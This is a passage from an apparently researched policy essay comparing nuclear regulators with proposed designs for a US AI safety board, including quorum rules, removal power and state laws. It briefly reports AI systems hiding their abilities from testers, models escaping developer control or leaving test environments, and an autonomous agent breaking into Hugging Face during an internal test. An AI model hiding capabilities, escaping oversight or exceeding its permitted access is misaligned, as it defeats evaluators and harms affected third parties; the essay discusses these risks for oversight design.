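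Power companies and many politicians soon complained that the reviews took too long. Japan had 54 reactors before the accident, and only 14 had restarted by the end of 2024. The owner of the Tomari 3 reactor in Hokkaido applied in 2013 and waited until 2025 for approval. Meanwhile, Japan burned a lot of imported gas and coal, which was expensive and harmed people's health.

The commission was responsible for only part of this delay. Owners decided to scrap many of the older reactors instead of paying to upgrade them. Courts stopped some reactors that the commission had approved, and companies sought the consent of local governments, which could take years. Two reactors at TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant passed their safety review in 2017 but were still idle eight years later. The commission kept them shut for more than two of those years after finding serious failures in the plant's security.

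Japan's government could still influence its nuclear regulator through appointments. Kunihiko Shimazaki, a seismologist whom power companies considered too strict, left the commission in 2014 when his short first term ended. The government gave a seat to Satoru Tanaka, a nuclear engineer who had received money from the industry.

A more serious dispute arose in 2023, when the government wanted some reactors to run for longer than 60 years and the commission had to change its rules to allow it. The commission, which usually acted unanimously, voted 4 to 1. The dissenter, the geologist Akira Ishiwatari, said the change was not based on new scientific knowledge or a need for greater safety. Even some members who voted for it complained that they had been rushed to meet the government's timetable. All five had legal protection from dismissal, so fear of being fired is unlikely to explain the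 majority's votes. They may have agreed with the policy, or thought that parliament should decide how long reactors could run.

### Britain's complaint about caution

Britain's regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), works at arm's length from ministers. It belongs not to the energy department but to the Department for Work and Pensions, which also oversees workplace safety. The ONR has over 600 staff and recovers about 95 percent of its costs from the companies it regulates. It can order a company to shut down a dangerous operation.

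In 2025 the British government asked a taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton to propose reforms. In *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, Fingleton (2025) wrote that Britain had an excellent safety record and regulators who were independent and trusted. He also called it the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects and blamed this partly on "extreme risk aversion". He thought the system punished failure but could not reward success, much as American critics say of the NRC.

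British law helps explain the caution. A company must take a precaution unless its cost is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit, so it may have to pay for precautions that cost more than they are worth. The NRC's 2026 radiation proposal would let a company stop adding precautions once the cost exceeded the benefit. Fingleton found that British companies often went well beyond what British law required.

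Some of this caution came from the companies. One told the taskforce that it had decided against building with prefabricated modules, which could have saved a lot of time and money, partly because it thought the regulator would object, but the regulator said that nobody had asked it.

Other problems came from having too many regulators. At Winfrith, a closed nuclear site in Dorset, a specialist contractor spent four years removing asbestos under an approved plan. Then different regulators took over, and the site's operator had to get its own asbestos licence, although the contractor already had one. The work stopped for a year, at a cost of about £8.5 million, and the contractor then resumed it in the same way. A rule about which regulator had the final say could have prevented this, but making the regulators less independent would not have.

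Fingleton wanted the government to set a national standard for tolerable risk. A new five-member Commission for Nuclear Regulation would make the most important decisions. The ONR's chief inspector would chair it, and the prime minister would appoint its independent members. Politicians would set the general standard and specialists would apply it to particular cases, although the commission would also write guidance on acceptable risk, which makes this division less clear.

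He insisted that safety decisions remain free from outside intervention. But the commission would also have a duty to promote speed and low cost, second to its duty to protect people and enable the use of nuclear technology. He also did not specify when a prime minister could remove its members. He cited the NRC as a model and said it took no direction from other government departments. By the time he reported in November 2025, President Trump had weakened the NRC's independence.

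The ONR welcomed the report and promised to maintain rigorous standards, according to the legal news service Out-Law. The UK Government accepted all 47 recommendations in principle. It immediately put a single lead regulator in charge of each nuclear project and expects to complete the reforms by the end of 2027, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation*.

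### France's merger of experts and decision-makers

On January 1, 2025, France instead merged its nuclear regulator with the public institute that did most of the regulator's technical analysis. The regulator had been an independent authority since 2006, led by five commissioners with fixed terms, and the institute had about 1,700 people. The merged body is the Nuclear Safety and Radiation Protection Authority, known by its French initials as ASNR.

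The government was planning a new series of reactors and thought a single body would decide more quickly. Many of the institute's staff opposed the merger. They valued the separation because the institute published its own advice, which let outsiders see when the regulator had departed from it. The National Assembly rejected the merger in 2023, but parliament approved it the following year. The new authority can still publish its experts' findings, but those experts now work for the organization that makes the decision.

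The merger brought France's experts closer to the people who use their advice, but it did not give the president more power to fire the commissioners. The distance between experts and decision-makers matters a great deal in a dispute like Davis-Besse, where outsiders could not easily learn what the NRC's staff had thought. The NRC has always employed its own analysts, so the French arrangement is now more like the American one. The French state also owns the company that runs all the country's power reactors, so a regulator that orders a shutdown costs its own government money. The NRC mostly avoids this problem.

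### What so few accidents can prove

No systematic study appears to have compared the independence of countries' nuclear regulators with the safety records of their reactors. Such a study would be hard to do well because there have been so few serious accidents.

Suppose five accidents had happened worldwide, and half of all reactor operation had taken place under independent regulators. If independence halved the risk, each accident would have had a 1 in 3 chance of happening under an independent regulator. The chance that most of the five happened under independent regulators would be about 21 percent, and that outcome would make independence look dangerous.

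Accidents are even harder to interpret. Three Mile Island happened under the NRC, which was legally independent. The Soviet state built, ran and regulated the Chernobyl plant, but the reactor involved in the 1986 accident also had a design flaw, not shared by Western plants, that could make its power surge. The three meltdowns at Fukushima had a single cause, so they count as one piece of evidence about Japan's regulator.

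Researchers can get more data by including less serious events. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), a statistical study of nuclear accidents, uses a database with more than three times as many events as earlier studies that relied on the official international severity scale. It notes that studies of past accidents have almost always found engineers' risk estimates much too low. But including minor events can make regulators harder to compare, because a strict agency may discover and report more of them than a lax one, so its plants could look less safe.

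Even if there were more accidents to study, it would be difficult to separate the effects of independence from those of other changes. Japan's 2012 reform simultaneously moved the regulator within government, replaced its leaders, introduced new safety rules and placed new limits on staff careers. If Japanese plants are safer now, sea walls and backup power supplies may have contributed more than the commissioners' terms of office, although a weaker regulator might never have required them.

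Regulation can also become stricter without independence. In *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, Benson (2022) measured the regulatory burden on American nuclear plants and found a turning point around 1970, when requirements multiplied and licences began to take longer. The Atomic Energy Commission still both promoted and regulated nuclear power at the time. Public opposition and lawsuits such as the one over Calvert Cliffs probably explain some of the change.

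Comparing plants within one country avoids many of these problems, because they all have the same regulator and the same law. *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity*, by Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen, compares American nuclear plants. It found that less experienced inspectors were disproportionately likely to work at plants far from the NRC's regional offices, and that who inspected a plant partly explained differences in safety. The commissioners' legal protection was the same for every plant, so it cannot explain those differences. Even if a government protects its regulator's leaders, remote plants may still be less safe if they get inexperienced inspectors.

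## How far the comparison with AI holds

Applying the NRC's history to AI means comparing two very different technologies, a problem that comparisons between countries' nuclear regulators don't have. Many people who call for a nuclear-style AI regulator also have a nuclear body other than the NRC in mind.

### Which nuclear body people mean

At a Senate subcommittee hearing on May 16, 2023, a senator suggested the NRC as a model for regulating AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "a great analogy", according to Reason's *OpenAI Chief Sam Altman Wants an FDA-Style Agency for Artificial Intelligence*. Another witness, the AI researcher Gary Marcus, preferred the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves new medicines. The law firm Pillsbury noted that senators from both parties supported creating a federal AI agency.

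For international control, however, Altman cited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*. Six days later, in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), he and two co-founders called for "something like an IAEA" to oversee superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than AGI. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, soon backed the idea, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has also cited the IAEA as an example.

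The NRC decides whether a company may run a particular reactor. The IAEA's inspectors check that governments are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, but the agency cannot license a power plant or shut one down. OpenAI likened its proposed international body to the IAEA, but the proposal looks more like an international NRC. The body would have tested AI systems against safety standards and restricted their deployment, which are mostly the powers of a licensing agency. Models below a threshold of capability or computing power would have been exempt.

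Critics of the nuclear comparison have mostly objected to using the IAEA and weapons control as models. Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, doubted that the agency's system would suit AI. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that the nuclear framework raises unrealistic hopes and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. Some of these objections matter less for a domestic safety board, which would not need foreign governments to admit its inspectors. But it would have no authority over AI developed abroad, as Senator Richard Durbin pointed out at the 2023 hearing.

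In 2023, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a framework that came closer to the NRC model, though it did not name the NRC. The framework, published by Blumenthal's office, would require developers of sophisticated general-purpose AI to get licences from an independent body that could audit them. Strict conflict-of-interest rules would limit industry's influence over the body and the movement of staff between it and the companies it regulates.

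Their next proposal was the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill introduced that September. It would put a testing programme inside the Department of Energy rather than in an independent body. Developers of the largest models would have to take part before releasing them, or pay at least $1 million a day. Within about a year, the Energy Secretary would recommend a permanent system to Congress, including licensing requirements and perhaps a new agency.

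Altman had changed his position by May 2025, when he told senators that "none of this is rocket science" and that the country should keep doing what had worked (Fortune, 2025).

By 2026 the most prominent proposals were modelled on bodies other than the NRC. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, chose the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed mandatory outside tests of the most capable AI models and a government power to block their release. He thought AI might later resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" and need stricter control. In July Hassabis proposed an industry-funded standards body modelled on FINRA, the private organization that oversees American stockbrokers under government supervision. Three days later the White House was reviewing a similar plan, according to *The U.S. Is About to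 Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy.

### What reactors and advanced AI have in common

A reactor accident can harm people who never chose the risk, and so could AI that helps someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. The evidence for the worst AI harms is weaker than the evidence for reactor accidents because it comes mainly from tests and forecasts rather than past disasters. Khlaaf (2023), in *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy*, called the claimed extinction risk from AGI "hypothetical and unproven". Three years later, Amodei wrote that serious risks had clearly arrived, citing the hacking abilities of an Anthropic model. He knows that model well, but he has a commercial interest in people believing it is powerful. A board could test whether models help with cyberattacks without first settling the argument about extinction.

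In both industries, the companies know more than the officials who regulate them. The government was better placed with nuclear power because it had owned the technology before private companies did, and federal scientists already understood reactors when the first utilities applied for licences. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) counted only five to ten American firms building the most advanced AI. An AI board would have to recruit many of its experts from the companies it regulates or rely on what those companies tell it.

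Governments also want both technologies to grow quickly, and AI has already become a reason to loosen nuclear regulation. President Trump's 2025 order on the NRC listed AI first among the new industries that nuclear energy could power. In April 2026, the NRC proposed faster licensing for very small reactors, partly to help supply data centres (Acharya, 2026, *NRC proposed rule aims for speedier microreactor licensing*).

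Guerra and Khlaaf (2025), in *Fission for Algorithms*, a report for the AI Now Institute, accuse the government of using an AI race to justify discarding safety standards that lasted through the Cold War. They object to weakening nuclear rules for the sake of AI, not to comparing the two technologies. They note that AI companies want another 5 to 50 gigawatts by 2028, while a nuclear plant often takes 10 to 20 years to develop and a large reactor supplies about one gigawatt. Faster licensing could therefore do little to meet that demand in time. AI companies have also invested in the nuclear firms they hope will supply them, so they have a stake in how strictly the NRC treats those firms.

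AI was only one of Trump's reasons, and Congress had been pressing the NRC to move faster since 2019. The NRC also later proposed keeping its radiation risk model, contrary to part of what Guerra and Khlaaf feared. Still, the pressure they describe would probably be stronger on a board that regulated AI itself. The AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Independence* warns that the Department of Energy has an incentive to speed up AI adoption. The 2025 bill would have that department test AI for danger, much as the Atomic Energy Commission once judged the safety of reactors it was promoting.

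### Risk without a unit

Nuclear engineers can express a reactor's danger as a number, though it took them a long time to learn how. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed a way to compare technological risks with the benefits people received. The government's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 applied this kind of thinking to whole plants, estimating the chance that a core would melt, the chance that radioactive material would then escape, and the illness and death that would follow.

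Suppose a reactor has a 1 in 20,000 chance of core damage per year, and 1 in 10 such accidents would cause a large release. The chance of a large release is then 1 in 200,000 per year. If a release exposed the population to a million person-rem, the NRC's linear risk model would predict 500 deaths. Dividing 500 by 200,000 gives an average of 0.0025 deaths per year, or one every 400 years. Any of these numbers could be wrong, but a critic can identify which one and say how far off it is.

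The 1975 study had serious faults. Its analysts had poor data on how often equipment failed, and they overlooked causes such as earthquakes and ageing parts. The NRC moved away from it in 1979. That March, operators at Three Mile Island misread what was happening and switched off an essential safety system. The accident showed that engineers had underestimated human error, but the study had rated that type of accident among the most likely. The accident revived interest in the study's method.

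AI has no agreed equivalent of a rem or of core damage per year. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill defines an advanced system as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. This is somewhat like classifying reactors by electrical output. It identifies large models, but a large model may be harmless and a smaller one may be good at designing viruses. The Energy Secretary could propose a better definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution.

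The bill's testing programme would also collect data on the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents". Its definition of an incident covers threats to critical infrastructure, damage to labour markets, and any case in which a system acts against its instructions. A count that combined all of these would be of little help in estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

The risk from AI is hard to estimate partly because it depends on people. Engineers can estimate how often a pump fails from the records of similar pumps, but the chance that someone uses AI to make a weapon depends on who has access and what they want. The bill also anticipates that AI systems may hide their abilities from testers. The NRC's mock attacks on power plants are a better precedent here than its accident calculations, because they test whether the guards can stop a capable attacker without requiring anyone to predict how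 often attackers will come. The bill would similarly have experts try to defeat a model's safeguards.

Regulation is possible without a unit. The Atomic Energy Commission had been licensing private reactors under the 1954 law for about two decades when the 1975 study appeared. But without a unit, arguments about how strict to be are harder to resolve. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a recent OpenAI proposal for leaving the measurement methods, danger thresholds and testing institutions largely undeveloped. The Carnegie Endowment considers reducing this uncertainty one of a regulator's main tasks, and arguably the most important for now. That is a reason to give an AI board early access to companies' evidence, even if nobody can yet write a precise safety standard.

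### A reactor stays where it is

A nuclear plant stays in one place, so inspectors can work there every day, the NRC can order its owner to shut it down, and officials can plan evacuations for the surrounding area. Training an AI model produces a file of numbers, called weights, which anyone who obtains it can copy. If a company publishes the weights or a thief steals them, ordering the company to stop using the model does not stop other people from using their copies.

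A board therefore has to act before the weights leave the company, and theft matters more than it does at a power plant. Amodei wants binding security standards for this reason. The 2025 bill treats publishing a model as a form of deployment, so a developer would have to cooperate with government testers first. But because the bill defines deployment as giving access outside the company, its deployment ban would not stop a developer from using a dangerous model internally, though the developer would still have to hand over information on request.

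A model that stays on its developer's computers is easier to control because the developer can switch it off for every customer at once, perhaps faster than a utility can replace the output of a large reactor. Lawfare reports that in 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and forced the company to disable it. The government later lifted the restriction.

Licensing also needs a step that companies cannot easily bypass. The AI Now Institute observes that the FDA is powerful because a company cannot sell a drug without its approval, while AI has only scattered checks like this. Reactors are easier to license because nobody can build and fuel a power plant unnoticed. For AI, OpenAI suggested tracking computing power and energy use. This could reveal a company training a very large model, but it might miss someone running a stolen copy, which takes far less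 equipment than training the original.

### The pace of review and the pace of AI

Trump gave the NRC 18 months to decide on a new reactor, which was fast by the agency's standards. Rivals are likely to overtake a leading AI model much sooner. The table divides some of the NRC's times by seven weeks, a figure assumed purely for illustration as the time a typical model leads.

| Step at the NRC | Time | Number of assumed seven-week leads |
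|---|---|---|
| Period for outsiders to file objections | 60 days | 1.2 |
| Average commission vote on a policy or rule after the 2019 reform law | 270 days | 5.5 |
| Construction review for Clinch River | 14 months | 9 |
| Trump's deadline for a new reactor | 18 months | 11 |
| Planned review of NuScale's first design | 42 months | 26 |

On that assumption, an AI board that copied the NRC's procedure would still be waiting for objections when a typical leading model was overtaken. Even if each model led for six months, three would be overtaken during an 18-month review, and the company might no longer want to release the model under review.

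The comparison exaggerates the problem in some ways. A model that is no longer the best may still have millions of users, and its successor may be only slightly more capable. Reviewers also learn from earlier cases, as the NRC's staff did with NuScale. And much of a reactor review concerns things that have no equivalent in AI, such as local geology and concrete quality.

Writing rules is a harder problem than conducting individual reviews. Congress asked for a new framework for advanced reactors in 2019, and the NRC took about seven years to complete it. Amodei wrote that AI took four years to go from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He thought that detailed legislation in 2023 or 2024 might have imposed useless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore first supported laws requiring companies to disclose their safety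 tests, and later called for power to block a release. Waiting has a drawback too, since by his own account policymakers were at least a year behind by June 2026.

### Which complaints about the NRC would carry over

An AI board could easily come to depend on the companies it regulates, because there are so few of them. Marcus warned in 2023 that large firms might capture an agency and use expensive rules to keep out smaller rivals. Industry funding might add to this dependence. Hassabis wants companies to pay for the standards body, according to Claims Journal (2026). Nuclear companies pay most of the NRC's costs too, but Congress decides how much the agency may spend. Altman saw the small number of companies as an advantage, because officials could concentrate on a few developers. Outsiders can also test a released model, which makes a dangerous product harder to hide, though this does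 not help with unreleased models. At Davis-Besse, nobody outside the company and the NRC could have inspected the reactor head.

People disagree most about whether an AI regulator would be too cautious. Reason argued that the NRC had regulated nuclear power "to near death" and that a similar agency would deny people the benefits of AI while adding little safety. In August 2026 the investor David Sacks accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licences. Amodei replied that Silicon Valley libertarians tend to think all regulation slows technology down, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026).

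The NRC's record partly supports both men. An unbuilt reactor has few defenders, but a leading AI company has customers and investors who would complain at once if a board blocked its next model. A board might therefore rarely refuse a model outright, but its demands for more testing could still grow without limit. A nuclear company can argue against a precaution that costs more than $5,200 for each person-rem it avoids, but an AI company has no accepted figure to show that another month of tests is not worth the delay.

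Contested hearings would be hard to transfer to AI. The NRC presumes that people living within about 50 miles of a reactor have an interest in its licence. An AI model has no equivalent group, because a cyberattack carried out with it could affect someone on another continent. If a board admitted everyone who might be harmed, almost anyone would qualify, but requiring objectors to prove a particular threat to themselves might exclude nearly all of them.

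The complaint about unelected commissioners would also be more serious for an AI board, because AI could affect employment, education and war as well as safety. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) lists general usefulness as one way AI differs from nuclear weapons, and this difference is equally important in the comparison with reactors. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* says that democratic processes should determine the pace of AI innovation. Few people would want five officials with fixed terms to decide how quickly machines replace office workers. The objection would be weaker for a board limited to a few catastrophic dangers, such as the four that Amodei lists: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that worsens the others.

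But the government's treatment of Fable 5 also strengthens the case for keeping an AGI safety board at a distance from politicians. Officials restricted the model and then lifted the restriction through informal negotiations, and the White House put similar pressure on OpenAI. Lawfare reports that neither the developers nor, apparently, the government thought this improvised approach was working. Amodei wants any power to block a model to come with safeguards against political favouritism. A company that must negotiate privately with the White House has reason to fear that its rivals will get better terms, and the public cannot tell whether officials lifted a restriction because the model had become safer.

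## How an AGI safety board could be built under the present law

Congress probably cannot protect the members of an AGI safety board from being fired if the board issues binding rules or licences. Under the Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling, a president must be free to dismiss officials who enforce the law against private parties, and forbidding a company to release an AI model would almost certainly count as such enforcement.

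A board with less power might be more likely to survive a legal challenge. The Supreme Court majority accepted that some offices may have no "executive or even sovereign power attached", as quoted in the law firm Gibson Dunn's summary, *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026). It also left open whether presidents may fire the heads of agencies that belong to Congress. Congress might therefore be able to protect experts from being fired by the president if they only investigate AI companies and publish what they find. But companies and officials could ignore the experts, just as the NRC's commissioners rejected their own Inspector General's findings about Davis-Besse.

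The Congressional Research Service lists measures Congress can still apply to a board that can give orders: quorum rules, supermajority votes, required procedures, Senate confirmation and narrower powers. It warns that some of these could leave an agency unable to act quickly, or at all.

### A board that loses two members

Suppose an AI board has five members, like the NRC, and a company wants to release a powerful new model. Two members favour the release and three oppose it. The president wants the model released, so he fires two of the opponents and leaves their seats empty. Two supporters and one opponent remain.

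What happens next depends on the quorum, the number of votes the board needs to act, and the default, which is what the company may do if the board does nothing. The table shows the outcome before and after the firings.

| Board's rules | Release needs approval: five members | Release needs approval: after the firings | Release allowed unless the board objects: five members | Release allowed unless the board objects: after the firings |
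|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quorum of three, majority of those present | Blocked | Released | Blocked | Released |
| Quorum of three, four votes to act | Blocked | Blocked | Released | Released |
| Quorum of four, majority of those present | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Released |
| Quorum of four, four votes to act | Blocked | Blocked | Released | Released |

The top row shows the NRC's arrangement. *Commission Quorums* (Bednar and Phillips 2026), a study of 76 federal commissions, uses the NRC as its example of a body in which two members can act for the whole commission if only three attend. On an AI board with the same rules, the president could reverse a decision without appointing anyone.

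A quorum of four or a four-vote rule would prevent this if the company needed the board's approval to release a model, but neither would help if the company could go ahead unless the board objected. The four-vote rule would then make things worse, because three of the five members could not block a release even before the president fired anyone. Congress could avoid this by requiring four votes to approve a release but only two or three to halt one.

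If Congress required four votes to approve a model and capped each party at three of the board's five seats, the president's party could not approve a model alone. The president could still fill the other two seats with friendly independents, as the NRC's statute allows.

Exceptions for vacancies also need care. The Federal Reserve Board has seven seats and needs five votes for certain actions, but when fewer than five members are in office, the remaining members may take those actions by unanimous vote. This is sensible when seats are empty by accident, but on an AI board it would let a president obtain a unanimous vote by firing everyone who disagreed.

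### Who gains when the board cannot act

A president may also want to stop the board from acting, which he can do by firing members until it loses its quorum. If companies need the board's approval to release models, this would block the models of a company he dislikes. If companies may release models unless the board objects, it would free all of them from the board's control. With five members in office, he would have to fire three to break a quorum of three, but only two to break a quorum of four. A higher quorum therefore makes the board harder to take over but easier to stop from acting.

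Lost quorums paralyze federal boards often enough that the designers of an AGI safety board should plan for them. Bednar and Phillips found that at least six federal bodies lost their quorums in the first six months of Trump's second term, in many cases because he had fired members. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission lost its quorum when he removed two of its four remaining commissioners. Senate delay can have the same effect. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals against dismissal, had no quorum from 2017 to 2022 because the Senate was slow to confirm nominees of both parties.

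A company may not build a reactor without a permit from the NRC, so a president who wants new reactors needs a working commission. But a plant that already has a licence may keep running unless the NRC orders it to stop, which favoured the owner at Davis-Besse. An AI board would have the same difficulty with models already in use. Congress could make approvals expire after a year, but if the board lost its quorum and could not renew them, millions of people might lose a service they relied on, and the president would be under great pressure to ignore the law.

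Bednar and Phillips suggest a quorum that exists only while members of different parties are in office. They would count members in office rather than members present, so that one party could not stop the board by staying away. In The Bulwark's *The Supreme Court Broke Independent Agencies*, Phillips argues that this requirement should survive the ruling because it does not protect anyone's job. The president could fire any member, but the agency could not act until the Senate confirmed replacements.

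A quorum requiring members of both parties would have been a real protection at the NRC. In early 2026 Trump could have fired its two Democrats and left three commissioners to run the agency. With a bipartisan quorum, firing them would have held up the reactor permits he wanted. But a reader of Phillips's article objected that a president may want an agency to be unable to act. On an AI board, the quorum would discourage firings only if companies needed its approval and the president wanted them to have it.

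Two bills now before Congress differ on what AI companies could do before the government acts. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, companies could keep running their systems unless the Department of Homeland Security ordered them to slow or shut them down, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. A president could prolong that pause by leaving posts in the department empty.

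Congress could also let someone else decide cases when the board has no quorum. Bednar and Phillips would let people with cases before a commission that lacks a quorum go to a federal court. An AI company with a stalled application could ask a judge to apply the legal standard, and the government could ask a judge to halt a dangerous model. A president cannot fire federal judges, so he would gain less by breaking the board's quorum. But most judges know little about AI, so they would depend on the evidence that auditors and the board's staff had already collected.

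The staff would also need clear limits. Courts have let employees keep using powers that a board delegated to them before it lost its quorum. At the NRC, staff supervised by the chairman make many decisions without a commission vote. If an AI board worked the same way, a president could empty most of its seats and still direct its work through the chairman he had chosen. Congress could prevent this by listing the decisions that only the members may make.

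Senate confirmation protects a board most when the president's opponents control the Senate, because he needs some of their votes to replace any members he fires. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 seats from January 2027, so Trump would then need Democratic votes to replace members of an AI board. A president whose own party controlled the Senate could replace them much more easily.

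Most federal commissions also let members stay after their terms end until a successor takes office. The NRC has no such rule, so when David Wright's term ended in July 2025, it was left with only the three members it needs for a quorum. The rule would not keep a member in office if the president fired them.

### Standards, reasons and expiry dates

Vague standards such as the NRC's "adequate protection" give considerable power to whoever controls the agency. Justice Neil Gorsuch thinks Congress set such standards partly because it expected agencies to be independent. He wrote that the 1935 precedent made them "more tempting repositories for delegated powers", as quoted in Epstein Becker Green's *What the Most Important Separate Opinion of the October 2025 Term Means*. If Congress now told an AI board to prevent "unreasonable risk", it would be letting the president decide what was unreasonable.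 Gorsuch also urged his colleagues to use other legal doctrines to restrain agencies with broad powers, so vague instructions could expose the board to lawsuits.

Anthropic's draft bill for Congress is much more specific. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term danger of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of damage above $1 billion. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. The bill sets how large the harm must be, but officials would still have to decide how likely it must be to count as foreseeable. NRC staff had similar freedom to interpret "reasonable assurance" at Davis-Besse, where they ended up demanding absolute proof of a problem.

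Under the same draft, only the Commerce Department could seek to stop a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge. This would make it hard for a president to punish a company that displeased him, but he could still protect a company he liked, because he can fire a Commerce Secretary who wants to go to court. Congress could also let state attorneys general ask the judge, if courts accepted that a state had enough at stake to sue.

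Written reasons are easier to require because, according to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for agencies. Congress could require an AI board to publish its staff's recommendation, each member's vote and any dissent before a release took effect. That rule would have made the NRC officials who dropped the Davis-Besse shutdown write down their reasons before anyone knew about the hole in the reactor. Members who can be fired may dissent less openly. But Commissioner Matthew Marzano published his objections to the inspection cuts in March 2026, even though he had told senators the previous autumn that he thought Trump could dismiss him.

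Congress also has to consider how it would take the board's powers back. A president who had come to control the board could veto a law that weakened it. If the powers expired after, say, five years, Congress could end them by doing nothing. But a president who wanted no regulation could veto the renewal.

### Inspectors and evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Their nearest equivalents in nuclear regulation are the NRC's resident inspectors.

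A nuclear power company cannot remove the NRC's resident inspectors from its plants. Anthropic and OpenAI, however, made their promises voluntarily, so without a law they can limit what evaluators see or end the arrangement. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups told Senate leaders that such commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow" and asked for mandatory independent audits.

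Private evaluators are more independent of the president than the NRC's resident inspectors are. He controls the NRC, which decided in 2026 to cut its routine inspection hours by 38 percent, but he cannot order an outside organization to make a similar cut. Anthropic's draft bill would give him some influence over evaluators, because they would have to register with the Commerce Department. They would also have to report an imminent danger to the department within 72 hours. If Congress wanted evaluators who were independent of both the companies and the president, it could guarantee them access by law, have them report to Congress as well, and stop companies from choosing their own.

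Davis-Besse shows the limits of on-site inspection. The inspectors there saw many signs of the corrosion, but none exceeded a limit that would have forced the NRC to act, and they trusted the company to clean the reactor head. An evaluator at an AI company could likewise trust the company to deal with a strange test result. Congress or the board could therefore list the signs that an evaluator must report, such as a model leaving its test environment, even if the company has an innocent explanation.

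Evaluators inside a company could see models that nobody outside can test. In July 2026 an autonomous agent built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal OpenAI test that used an unreleased model. Broadband Breakfast noted that the AI Kill Switch Act might not cover such a case, because it excludes incidents in structured testing and applies to systems that companies offer to others. The FRONTIER Act, another bill, would let the Commerce Secretary restrict a model's development and internal use as well as its release, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

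Evaluators' reports also have to reach people who can act on them. The nuclear industry's own institute recorded serious problems at Seabrook, but the NRC's chairman had not read its reports. A board could neglect confidential AI audits in the same way unless the law required it to answer each serious finding in writing.

### Federal and state oversight at the end of 2026

No federal law requires a company to get approval before it releases an AI model. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary system in which the government examines the most advanced models before release. His Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing.

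On September 29, Trump and executives from Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page text commits the companies to monitor their models during training and use, to have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and to accept outside audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and Trump described it as the industry policing itself.

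Five days later Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who reports to him and his chief of staff. Trump did not say what authority the group would have, and nothing published by early October gave it a role in enforcing the accord, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*. The group is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, around the start of February 2027. Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the agency at the centre of the June ruling.

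Clayton has compared the group's task with financial regulation, in which the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission developed risk models with banks and brokers. The two agencies are very different precedents for an AI board, because the Federal Reserve's governors still have some protection from removal owing to the institution's history. An AI board would lack that history.

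States have gone further. According to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's guide for AI developers, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

These laws would also limit the damage if a president took over or paralysed a federal board, because he cannot fire state officials. Congress could remove this safeguard by overriding the state laws. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from adding their own rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting. In November one of its two authors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed keeping state laws that protect people more. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer took the same position that month in their outline of a bipartisan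 bill with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Companies object to following many different sets of rules, and one state's refusal to cooperate can delay a project for years, as happened at Seabrook.

Most of the leading bills would give emergency powers to the head of a cabinet department, whom the president could already fire before the June ruling. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed's framework is one exception, as it calls for an independent AI safety agency.

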